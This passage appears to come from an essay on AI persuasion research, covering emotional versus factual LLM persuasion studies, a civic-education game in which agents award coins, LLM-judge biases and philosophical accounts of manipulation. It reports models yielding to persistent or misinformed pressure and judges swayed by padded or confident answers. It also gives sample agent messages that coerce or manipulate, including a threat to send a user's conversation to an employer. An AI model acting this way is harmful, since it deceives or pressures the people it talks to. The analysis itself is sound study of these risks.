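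*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, came closer to a direct test of emotion. It analysed 632 Americans' views on whether people should be free to buy and sell kidneys. GPT-3.5 argued in favour, using one of four styles chosen at random: utilitarian arguments about overall welfare, arguments from moral duty, emotional arguments, or stories. The control group wrote down their own views instead. No message could exceed 100 words.

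| Style | Change straight after the chat, in SD | Change after one week, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Moral duty | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 |

(The first figure for stories comes from a calculation based on the reported test statistic.)

Sheen grouped the utilitarian and duty arguments as "rational" and the emotional arguments and stories as "intuitive". The two groups moved people by almost the same amount, 0.55 and 0.58 points on a nine-point scale, or about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who described themselves as intuitive decision-makers were no more responsive to the intuitive styles.

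But this grouping combines the strongest style, storytelling, with the weakest, emotional argument. Sheen's figures imply a change of roughly 0.8 points for stories and 0.35 for emotional arguments, and that gap would be just large enough to count as significant. The gap is still weak evidence, because the largest and smallest of four results will usually look different when they are picked out after the fact. But it is at least a reason not to treat the British storytelling prompt as a measure of emotional persuasion in general.

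After a week, the emotional style was the only one whose effect was no longer statistically significant. After seven weeks, only stories had a significant effect. These results do not show that emotional persuasion fades faster, because the effects at seven weeks were almost the same size (0.22 SD for stories, 0.19 for utilitarian arguments and 0.18 for emotional ones). By then, participants who had talked to the agent had not changed reliably more than those in the control group.

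Most studies measure opinions only before and after a conversation, so they can miss what happens in between. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to re-rate their belief in claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" after every message from GPT-5. Another model scored each message from 0 to 2 for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion. An appeal to credibility might cite a doctor.

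Participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group barely changed their beliefs, while the other changed them a lot early on and then drifted partway back. Conversations with more emotional appeals were more likely to belong to the second group. But in the main analysis of 32 people, neither logical nor emotional appeals had a clear relationship with the total change in belief, while appeals to credibility were associated with less persuasion. Moore and colleagues found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier experiment.

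The agent chose these appeals during the conversation, as Gemini did with fear and guilt, so the correlations may reflect the kind of user it was facing. The sample of 32 is also too small to distinguish between the appeals. The estimate for logic was nearly as negative as the estimate for credibility, although only the credibility estimate was statistically significant.

### Why facts may change more minds

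*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the best evidence on why facts work. The study compared an AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that both sides would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win a prize of up to £1,000. Each participant then had a text conversation with either a debater or an AI that had the information prompt. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

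Forty-three debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They made 54 percent more checkable claims than before but were 1 point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

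The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters in the first round wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6.

Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7, and they found the slower AI more human. If warmth were the source of the AI's advantage, the ratings for understanding and enjoyment should probably have fallen the most.

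Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants seemed largely unable to spot false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Facts might persuade people in several ways. Each claim could add a little support, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Long, rapid messages may leave them less time to think of objections. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so the success of factual agents does not prove that people reasoned carefully about the facts.

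The number of claims also doesn't explain some results. The coached debaters' 54 percent increase was about 1.6 extra claims, which implies only four or five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. In Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, agents that cited other people's opinions made about 12 claims, almost as many as the debating agents' 13, but were 2 points less persuasive. A poll result counts as a checkable claim even though it gives no reason for or against the policy.

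The advantage of facts also depends on having enough space to present them. An agent limited to a sentence or two cannot make 20 claims, which may partly explain why stealth persuasion has a small effect in the field. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months.

### Emotional style, length and missing facts

An emotional prompt may persuade less because it leaves less room for facts, not because feelings put people off. In the British experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. That figure can help predict how much more persuasive the information prompt would be than the storytelling prompt if they differed only in the number of claims.

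| Set of conversations | Extra claims with the information prompt | Predicted lead, in points | Actual lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first conversation | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Experiment 1, second conversation | 5.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Experiment 3 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The predictions are close, which suggests that stories did little harm beyond displacing facts. However, the 0.30 figure comes from the same conversations, so the predictions are not an independent test. The comparison with the basic prompt also fits this explanation less well, because storytelling agents in the third experiment made 2.6 more claims than agents with the basic prompt but were slightly less persuasive.

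Differences in length also make this comparison harder to interpret. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which emotional prompts persuaded less than logical ones. It also cites research showing that asking a model for different persuasive styles produces texts of very different lengths, and that limiting their length can weaken them. A factual agent could therefore be more persuasive because it writes more. In the contest with debaters, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers analysed them together. But the researchers did not vary the two independently, and the limits on the AI changed its length, speed and number of claims together.

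Sheen's limit of 100 words per message makes length less of a confound, and under that limit the rational styles were not more persuasive overall. This fits the idea that factual messages persuade more partly because they contain more material, but it is not strong support. Messages under the limit could still differ in length and informativeness, and the experiment could have missed a modest difference between styles.

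Emotion and information do not have to compete. Here is an emotional message about the 20-mile speed limit that keeps all three claims from the factual version (the message and its figures are invented):

> We had 46 injuries last year on our streets with a speed limit of 30, and your neighbour's little girl could be next. In the two districts that lowered the limit to 20, injuries fell by a fifth. Wouldn't you add 40 seconds to your drive for that?

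An experiment could compare an emotional message containing several factual claims with a calm message containing the same claims, then repeat the comparison with only one claim in each message. If emotional tone itself reduces persuasion, the calm message should be more persuasive in both comparisons. If emotional messages persuade less because they contain fewer facts, messages with more claims should be more persuasive regardless of tone. No published experiment with LLM agents appears to have made these comparisons for policy opinions.

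Keeping the lengths equal takes some care, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers in the debating contest corrected for this by giving the AI a new target each day:

new target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose an agent is meant to average 51 words per message but has averaged 70 over the first 40 percent of conversations. To finish close to 51 overall, it needs to average (51 − 0.4 × 70) ÷ 0.6, or about 38 words, in the rest. A researcher could use the same method to match the average message length of an emotional agent and a factual one, though individual messages could still differ in length.

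### Whether models write emotion badly

Perhaps the emotional strategies are good but the models carry them out badly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people may see an AI as less capable of empathy. In field experiments, human canvassers have changed attitudes through long personal conversations, but deep canvassing by LLMs ranked last among the strategies tested in Britain. The deep canvassing prompt told the agent to understand the user before giving any evidence, which left little time to argue in a chat of about seven turns.

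The contest with debaters offers some evidence against this explanation. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, so people gained no obvious advantage from the methods that models supposedly use badly. However, the persuaders chose their own methods, and they were typing to strangers, which may remove much of what makes an emotional appeal work in person.

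In a later experiment on charitable giving, participants rated Claude Opus 4.6 as more empathetic than professional canvassers and better at arousing their emotions. They also rated it higher on every other persuasive mechanism, so the ratings may just reflect that it had convinced them.

These findings make clumsy writing by the models a less likely explanation but do not rule it out. A better comparison would randomly assign both skilled people and models to argue either emotionally or factually. If emotional arguments worked for the people but not for the models, the models' writing would be the likely cause.

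### Opinions and signatures

Feelings may affect people's actions more than their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their petition experiments with eight strategies, each assigned to about 1,000 people. One was emotional activation, which used vivid imagery and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage. Another was anticipated regret, in which the agent led people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. Participants generally reported the feelings their agent's strategy was meant to produce.

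| Strategy | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to sign | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation, anticipated regret, appeals to identity, and facts about the impact of signing | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

If the groups were equal in size, the overall average of 19.7 points implies that the four strategies in the fourth row averaged about 19 points. The two emotional strategies must then have averaged at least 17, even if the other two did as well as possible. So emotional persuasion probably led to more signatures than facts about the issue did, by 1 to 4 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on such a gap is about 4 points either way.

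Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions of the petition and the worst for getting it signed. In the first petition experiment, the prompt to use facts moved opinions by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, but the signing rates were about the same. Across conditions in that experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on opinions and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The second experiment produced almost identical figures.

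The data therefore support a difference between opinions and signatures, but they do not show that feelings cause it. Helping people plan when and how to sign, which is hardly an emotional appeal, worked at least as well as arousing outrage. Most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters, who may need a prompt to act more than another reason to agree.

Facts can still affect behaviour in other settings. In *LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments*, researchers assigned strategies to agents that discussed eating meat or shopping at Amazon or Walmart. Factual appeals were particularly effective at changing attitudes and choices, while appeals to what other people do were less effective. This may be because someone choosing between two shops only needs a reason to prefer one, whereas a supporter who hasn't signed a petition already has a reason to sign.

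The kind of fact probably matters too. In the charity experiment, the agent explained what individual donations to Save the Children achieve, and people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. The experiment shows that facts about an action's impact can get people to act, but it had no emotional AI for comparison, so it does not show whether such facts work better than an appeal to pity.

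## Rewarding users for persuasive skill

On Market Street, the agents pay players for arguing back, whereas users in most of the experiments so far had no particular reason to do so. Prégent and Grinbaum describe the game as a way to cultivate citizens' deliberation skills, and the coins give players an incentive to practise.

A player needs at least 8 coins to buy enough food. The player meets six agents, each of which can award between 0 and 3 coins at the end of the conversation. A signature alone earns little, and the player earns more if the agent rates their expressiveness, reasoning and persuasion skills highly.

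### Earning eight coins

The exercise has no stated value for a bare signature. If it is 1 coin, a player who signs all six petitions without arguing finishes two coins short.

| Coins from the six agents | Total | Enough for the food? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | No |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | Yes, with 10 to spare |

A player can therefore reach the target by signing everything and making an effort twice, or by arguing well three times and ignoring the other half of the street. The target isn't demanding, since about 70 percent of players would reach it if the agents awarded 0, 1, 2 or 3 coins at random with equal chances.

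The incentive also changes as players collect coins. Someone who has 8 coins after three conversations has no stated use for more. Someone with 2 coins after four conversations needs the full 3 from both remaining agents, and someone with fewer than 2 can no longer succeed. If players can see their running total, the same person might argue hard with one agent and make little effort with the next for reasons unrelated to either agent's tone.

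The rule can also reward some dishonest play. If a player already supports the AI judges an agent is campaigning for, signing at once would be honest but would earn little. The player could instead pretend to object, raise a few good problems, let the agent answer them and then sign, earning coins for a change of mind that never happened. An opponent could do the same and sign without meaning it.

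Players can also copy the agent's manner, because the designer configures the agents to favor replies that match their interaction style. Someone facing an urgent agent might answer with exclamation marks. Others will tell the agent that it has decided to award them three coins, to see whether it complies.

### Self-persuasion

Users who put on an act may come to believe some of what they argue. Psychologists call this self-persuasion and have studied it since the 1950s. In a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King, students took turns giving a short talk in favour of a position, working from a prepared outline, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did. Janis and King noticed more improvising on those two topics, and in a follow-up they found that students who made up their own speech changed their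 opinions more than students who read one aloud.

Several explanations fit these results. People looking for arguments on one side don't look as hard for arguments on the other. They may also trust an argument more because they thought of it themselves, and they choose arguments they find convincing. All three explanations apply to a player who has to improvise a case in a chat window.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then answered questions just before they spoke. For example, on a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, they estimated the probability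 that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, a fact that would help one side. They also estimated that side's chance of winning most of the other debates on the same motion, and divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned on the issue.

Debaters were more likely to believe a fact if it helped the side they had just been randomly assigned, and they were more confident in that side's case. On both measures, the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The charity decisions showed only weak evidence of self-persuasion.

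To discourage debaters from merely sounding loyal to their side, Schwardmann and colleagues rewarded accurate estimates with a chance of a cash prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − estimate ÷ 100)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater thinks a statement has a 70 percent chance of being true. Reporting 70 gives a 91 percent chance of the prize if the statement is true and 51 percent if it is false, or 79 percent on average. Exaggerating to 90 lowers the average to 75 percent. In the online tournaments, raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not make factual beliefs less biased, which suggests debaters believed what they reported.

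After an hour of debate, participants could list more arguments for the opposing side, but the gap in beliefs between the two sides was about the same. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about facts, though they were just as overconfident in their side's case.

The effect is small compared with what a persuasive agent can do. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a quarter of a standard deviation would be about 6 points. That is the gap between people who argued opposite sides, so if both sides moved equally, each moved about 3 points. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their estimates are about 21 percent of the average effect in laboratory studies, perhaps because those studies chose more polarising issues or because journals prefer to publish large effects. The charity decision, their closest measure to a policy opinion, moved least.

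A reward for persuading others can change people's beliefs before they try to persuade anyone. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others were more confident in their own performance. Higher confidence made people more persuasive, so self-persuasion may benefit the person doing it. At the debating tournaments, too, speakers whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher.

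Theories disagree about whether a bigger reward should produce more self-persuasion. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a tedious task had been interesting. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, $20 was a good enough reason to say something untrue but $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 resolved their discomfort by changing their opinion to match their words. But if people persuade themselves by searching for arguments, a bigger reward should make them search more thoroughly and change their opinion more. Game coins that only buy imaginary vegetables are closer to the $1 reward, though for most people playing a game is a good enough reason to say almost anything.

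The direction of the effect on Market Street depends on which arguments earn coins. A player who opposes AI judges and earns coins by attacking them will probably end up more opposed. The same player would move the other way if the agent offered three coins for the best argument in favour. A designer who wanted signatures could use this to get players to persuade themselves. Argyle and colleagues tried a different technique, drawing out people's own reasons for changing their minds, and found no clear advantage over a generic message.

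### Playing to the grader

A player who wants coins has to guess what the agent responds to. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) compared people who expected an AI to assess them with people who expected a human. Those expecting an AI emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion, apparently because they assumed that an AI values analysis.

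Rewarding persuasive skill would make it harder to use the game to study emotional tone. A frightened player may write a calm, orderly reply because that seems likely to score well, and the transcript would then show less emotion than the player felt. Once players learn that expressiveness also counts, they could instead show more emotion than they feel. If the game shows each award straight away, players will have several chances to work out what the agents reward before the end of the street.

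Those tastes may have little to do with good reasoning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) padded chatbot answers by repeating the same points in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded answers higher about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4. All three models are long out of date, and the gap between them suggests better judges are harder to fool this way. But a player only needs to sway one agent's decision between 1 coin and 2.

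Confident wording may earn coins as well. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that LLM judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the content was the same. A player who writes "I'm not sure, but an AI judge might repeat old mistakes" could therefore earn less than one who says it certainly will. That would be a bad lesson from a game about deliberation, where admitting doubt is often very useful.

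The agent is also a poor choice of judge because it has a stake in the conversation. Experienced, impartial adjudicators scored the speeches at the debating tournaments, but on Market Street the agent trying to get the signature also scores the player's arguments. It may be generous to players who end up supporting its policy, whether or not they argued well, or it may rate an objection highly because it has started to agree.

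It is also unclear what persuasive skill means when the listener is a program. In the contest between AI and expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure skill by how far a human listener's opinion moved. An agent on Market Street can only estimate how persuasive the player would have been to somebody else, or report how far its own stated position moved. Ji's comparison with human raters suggests that even a neutral LLM judge would give many players the wrong one of the four possible awards.

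### Why a signature says little about opinion

Prégent and Grinbaum ask trainees whether they expect players to misrepresent their beliefs. Given the rule, some players very likely do. Unlike a signature in the British petition experiments, a signature on Market Street requires no sacrifice, may earn the player a coin, and disappears when the player buys food.

Suppose 1,000 players discuss AI judges, and 400 of them support the policy (all figures here are invented). If a tenth of the supporters refuse to sign because they are enjoying the argument, and a quarter of the opponents sign for the coins, the results look like this:

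| | Supporters | Opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Signatures | 360 | 150 | 510 |

The petition shows 51 percent support when true support is 40 percent, and nearly three in ten signatures come from people who oppose the policy. If urgent agents happen to be more generous to people who sign, so that half of the opponents sign instead of a quarter, the total rises from 510 signatures to 660. A researcher would conclude that urgency persuaded another 15 percent of the players, even though it changed nobody's mind.

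An agent can't easily correct for this by looking for liars, because it has little to go on besides the player's words, particularly if it has no memory of what the player told the previous agent. Someone testing an argument they don't believe, which is a respectable way to deliberate, may write the same words as someone pretending to believe it for coins.

Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, ran a game with a similar problem. Six players, each a person or an LLM agent, spent an hour in private one-to-one chats about which diet best balanced nutrition and climate. A player earned one point for changing someone else's opinion, and everyone who held the most popular opinion at the end earned three more. The top two players received double pay. The three-point bonus gave players a reason to declare whichever opinion they expected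 to be most popular.

Few people seem to have misreported their opinions for the reward. In games with only human players, participants changed their declared opinion after about 13 percent of conversations. When they talked to an agent without knowing it, they did so after only 4 of 134 conversations. The sample was small (97 students took an active part), and stating a preference about diets is quite different from selling a signature. Still, the result suggests that rewarding people for misreporting doesn't guarantee that they will do it.

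A private rating that has no effect on the coins would be more informative than a signature. It would remove the obvious reason to lie, but some of the coins' effect would remain, because a player who pretended to support a policy for five minutes may have moved slightly towards it. Researchers could also use the debating tournaments' scoring rule for factual questions, such as how often people appeal against small-claims rulings. That rule wouldn't work for the policy itself, since nobody can check whether an opinion is correct.

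### Talking the agent round

In the same 134 mixed conversations, the agents changed their declared opinion 43 times. Across the whole experiment, an agent's odds of switching were about six times a person's. Flamino and colleagues used GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, but later research has found the same imbalance.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans to consider one of 50 controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers on children. A control group read a fixed statement against their view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to oppose them. In half of these debates, the model also had personal information about the participant. Afterwards, the participant and the model rated their agreement again.

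| Average size of change, on a five-point scale | Participant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement (83 people) | 0.75 | – |
| Debated a standard chatbot (84) | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated a personalised chatbot (82) | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The model moved substantially towards the participant's side, though on average it ended nearer to neutral than to agreement. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two positions converged mainly because the model moved. Personalisation appeared to increase the shift on both sides, but the difference for participants was tiny.

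Jiang and colleagues' experiment is too small to support a firm conclusion that human opinions barely changed. After adjusting for the topic, participants who debated the standard chatbot changed by 0.12 points more than the control group, with a margin of error from about −0.22 to 0.46. The upper end is close to the half-point that Velez's team found for one overt conversation about basic income. The measure also ignores direction, so moving away from the chatbot's position counts the same as moving towards it. Inconsistent use of the scale counts as change too, which is why the control group appears to have changed by 0.75. The paper reports analysing 259 people, but the three groups add up to 249.

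The results give players little help in choosing tactics. The model shifted after 41 percent of messages with a logical appeal, 40 percent of those with an emotional appeal and 40 percent of those with a personal story. A classifier labelled the tactics correctly only about 73 percent of the time, so a one-point difference isn't meaningful. Because players chose their own tactics, even a larger difference wouldn't show that a tactic caused the shift.

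Other evidence suggests that persistence helps users persuade models. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) reports that models change their agreement with a claim more as a persuasive conversation continues, including when the claim is misinformation. In Jiang's debates, the chance of a shift in any one exchange fell over time, but small shifts can add up. University of Arizona News (2026) describes research on seven models that gave in to misinformed pressure and argument, a problem that could go unnoticed in one-off exchanges.

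Models don't always yield. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged a model's recommendations on a business case, and the harder they pushed, the harder the model defended its original answer. The difference may come from the task, because asking a model to check its own recommendation is different from stating an opinion, as participants did. It may also come from the model or its instructions. A designer can't assume either behaviour and would have to test the agents on Market Street with stubborn players before trusting their awards.

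Some entertainment games depend on agents giving in. In *Suck Up!*, the player is a vampire who has to talk LLM-run characters into inviting him into their homes. The game would be no fun if the characters never gave in, or if they always did. Players are expected to lie, and nobody would take a successful visit as evidence of what they believe. Market Street requires much the same skill but applies it to real policies, so a player may be unsure whether making a clever false statement is part of playing well or a failure of civic duty.

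An agent that gives way too easily may also treat its own shift as proof that the player argued well. A player who repeats a weak point until the agent agrees could then earn as many coins as one who found a real flaw in the policy. Players might not notice this, because participants in Jiang's study thought the gap had narrowed less than the researchers measured.

### Whether coins would make people argue back

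People usually seem less inclined to argue with an AI than with a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. He told some that their partner was another participant and others that it was an AI. In fact, an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

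Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said this was because it had no real opinions or its position was hard-coded. *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025) also found that consumers don't regard AI as a good target for persuasion. This belief is often wrong, given how readily GPT-4o changed its position in Jiang's debates.

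Arguing back strengthens a person's resistance to persuasion, just as debating strengthens a speaker's confidence in an assigned side. Each rebuttal makes the person produce another reason for what they already think. Someone who sees no point in rebutting an AI doesn't produce these reasons and is left with the AI's.

Three changes reduced or removed the AI's advantage. Tomaino told some participants that the AI could be persuaded, and they argued more. Giving participants the explicit goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. The advantage also disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer, as we would expect if it comes from how people behave in a conversation.

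Market Street combines two of these changes. The coins give players a goal, and rewarding persuasive skill implies that the agent can be impressed. So the game should make players argue more and make the agents less persuasive, at least when players defend their own views. But the loss may be limited. Suppose an agent moves people by 8 points when they know it is an AI, and by 6 when they think it is human. Tomaino's results suggest that the coins would eliminate some or all of the 2-point difference, but they don't suggest that the agent would also lose the other 6 points.

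The belief that AI is fixed may also matter less on subjects where people want facts. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that chatbots reduced such beliefs whether or not people recognised the chatbots as AI. A preference for morning exercise is mostly a matter of taste, so the social side of the conversation may affect the outcome more. Policies such as AI judges fall somewhere in between.

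DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT for three rounds. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and participants who saw it pushed back more. The pushback may have protected them, but the warning also gave them a reason to distrust the model's facts, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Coins would encourage people to push back without casting doubt on the agent, so their effect could be smaller.

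Flamino's game rewarded people for changing others' minds, and the human players rarely changed their own opinions when they talked to agents. They did so about four times as often when they talked to each other, although the same reward applied. They also rated the agents as less confident than the human players. The agents' weakness is a simpler explanation than the reward, so the result is not clear support for Tomaino.

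An experiment could easily isolate the effect of the coins on Market Street by paying some players for the quality of their arguments and others a fixed number of coins for finishing each conversation. Both groups would rate the policies privately before and after. If coins make people defend their views, the players paid for argument quality should move less towards the agent's position. But the average could combine two opposite effects, since players who earned their coins by making the agent's case might move furthest towards it. Assigning players at random to argue for or against the policy would separate these effects.

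## When emotional persuasion becomes manipulation

Prégent and Grinbaum give trainees a list of measures for dealing with ethical problems. One measure is to correct "unacceptable manipulative practices" by changing a system's design or restricting its use. To apply it to Market Street, a trainee has to decide whether an agent that frightens or flatters players is manipulating them. Someone who thinks it obviously is might argue like this:

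1. Influencing people in a way that bypasses or degrades their reasoning is manipulation.
2. Emotional appeals bypass or degrade people's reasoning.
3. So an agent that uses emotional appeals manipulates people.

The conclusion follows only if the second premise is true of every emotional appeal. If some appeals leave people's reasoning intact, a designer needs a way to tell which ones.

### What manipulation is

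*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of influence. A hypothetical agent campaigning against surveillance cameras could use any of them.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | The cameras picked out the wrong person 12 times last year. The council's report is public if you'd like to check. |
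| Coercion | Leaves no acceptable alternative, usually because of a threat | Sign, or I'll send this conversation to your employer. |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | The cameras picked out the wrong person 1,200 times last year. |
| Manipulation without deception | Exploits a weakness in the person's decision-making | You said you might lose your job. It must be awful, not knowing. Anyway, will you sign? |

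El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They also point out that real conversations mix manipulation with rational persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and shames a client about their body.

The last message in the table resembles an example from the philosopher Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). A couple are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. The man tells his partner nothing false, but he reminds her that her employer may be planning layoffs, because she will be easier to bully when she is anxious. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. Her anxiety about layoffs may be reasonable, but it has no bearing on which family to visit.

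*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, both of which people usually notice.

El-Sayed and colleagues call a system's output manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if this is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Unlike the other two definitions, this one doesn't require intent, so researchers can apply it to an LLM without deciding whether LLMs have intentions.

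Whether an open guilt trip, such as "You'd be selfish not to sign," counts as manipulation depends on the definition. For Susser and colleagues, a player who sees what the agent is doing can take it into account, so the agent has at most tried to manipulate them and failed. On Noggle's definition, the message is manipulative if the agent thinks the player has no reason to feel guilty. On El-Sayed's, it is manipulative if it is likely to work by distorting the player's judgement.

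The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because people ordinarily call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. This is a strong objection, since people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. Noggle has more recently argued that such pressure works through weakness of will, when people do something they judge to be a mistake.

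Secrecy still matters on Market Street. Players know that the agent is trying to get a signature, but they may not know that its system prompt includes an instruction to frighten them.

### Whether emotional appeals bypass reasoning

The argument against emotional agents depends on an ambiguity in the word "bypass". In the literal sense, an influence bypasses reasoning if it changes what people do without their thinking about it, as many people imagine subliminal advertising does. That would clearly be manipulation, but few emotional appeals work that way, and a player who is afraid of cameras, for example, is still thinking about them.

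On the loose reading, an influence bypasses reasoning if it relies on anything besides evidence and argument. Many emotional appeals fit this description, but so do graphic smoking warnings that contain no new information and requests to imagine how you would feel in another person's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses both as examples of influence that doesn't seem manipulative. The argument therefore fails, because its first premise is plausible only on the literal reading and its second only on the loose one.

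It is better to argue that feelings degrade reasoning than that they bypass it, but feelings can also improve reasoning. Noggle draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions direct people's attention and determine which questions they ask. Fear, for example, makes someone notice an approaching tornado and ignore the dishes. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite research in which advising people to "be rational" could steer them away from the choices that would benefit them most.

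So the more useful question is whether the facts warrant the feeling. Noggle's account suggests three ways in which they might not:

- **The belief behind the feeling is false.** Othello is jealous because Iago has led him to believe, wrongly, that his wife is unfaithful.
- **It is the wrong feeling for the situation.** Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when only disappointment would be appropriate.
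- **The feeling gives something more weight than it deserves.** The woman's worry about her job affects the decision about the holidays.

An appeal that avoids these faults isn't manipulative, however vivid it is. In one of Noggle's examples, someone describes starving children in detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle doesn't regard this as manipulation, even though it persuades by making the listener sad.

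It is less clear whose standards determine what the facts warrant. Noggle uses the speaker's own, by analogy with lying, since a person who sincerely says something false isn't lying. Werner (2024) calls this approach "influencer-centered" in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. On this view, a sincere racist who spreads fear of a minority isn't manipulating anyone, although Noggle says he may be doing something worse.

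This standard is hard to apply to an LLM agent, because nobody knows whether the agent has a view about how frightened a player should be. A designer can instead compare the agent's messages with the available evidence. But Noggle doubts there is an objective standard for how much fear or anger a situation calls for, and reasonable people will disagree about many cases. This method will therefore be more reliable for identifying gross exaggeration than for deciding close cases.

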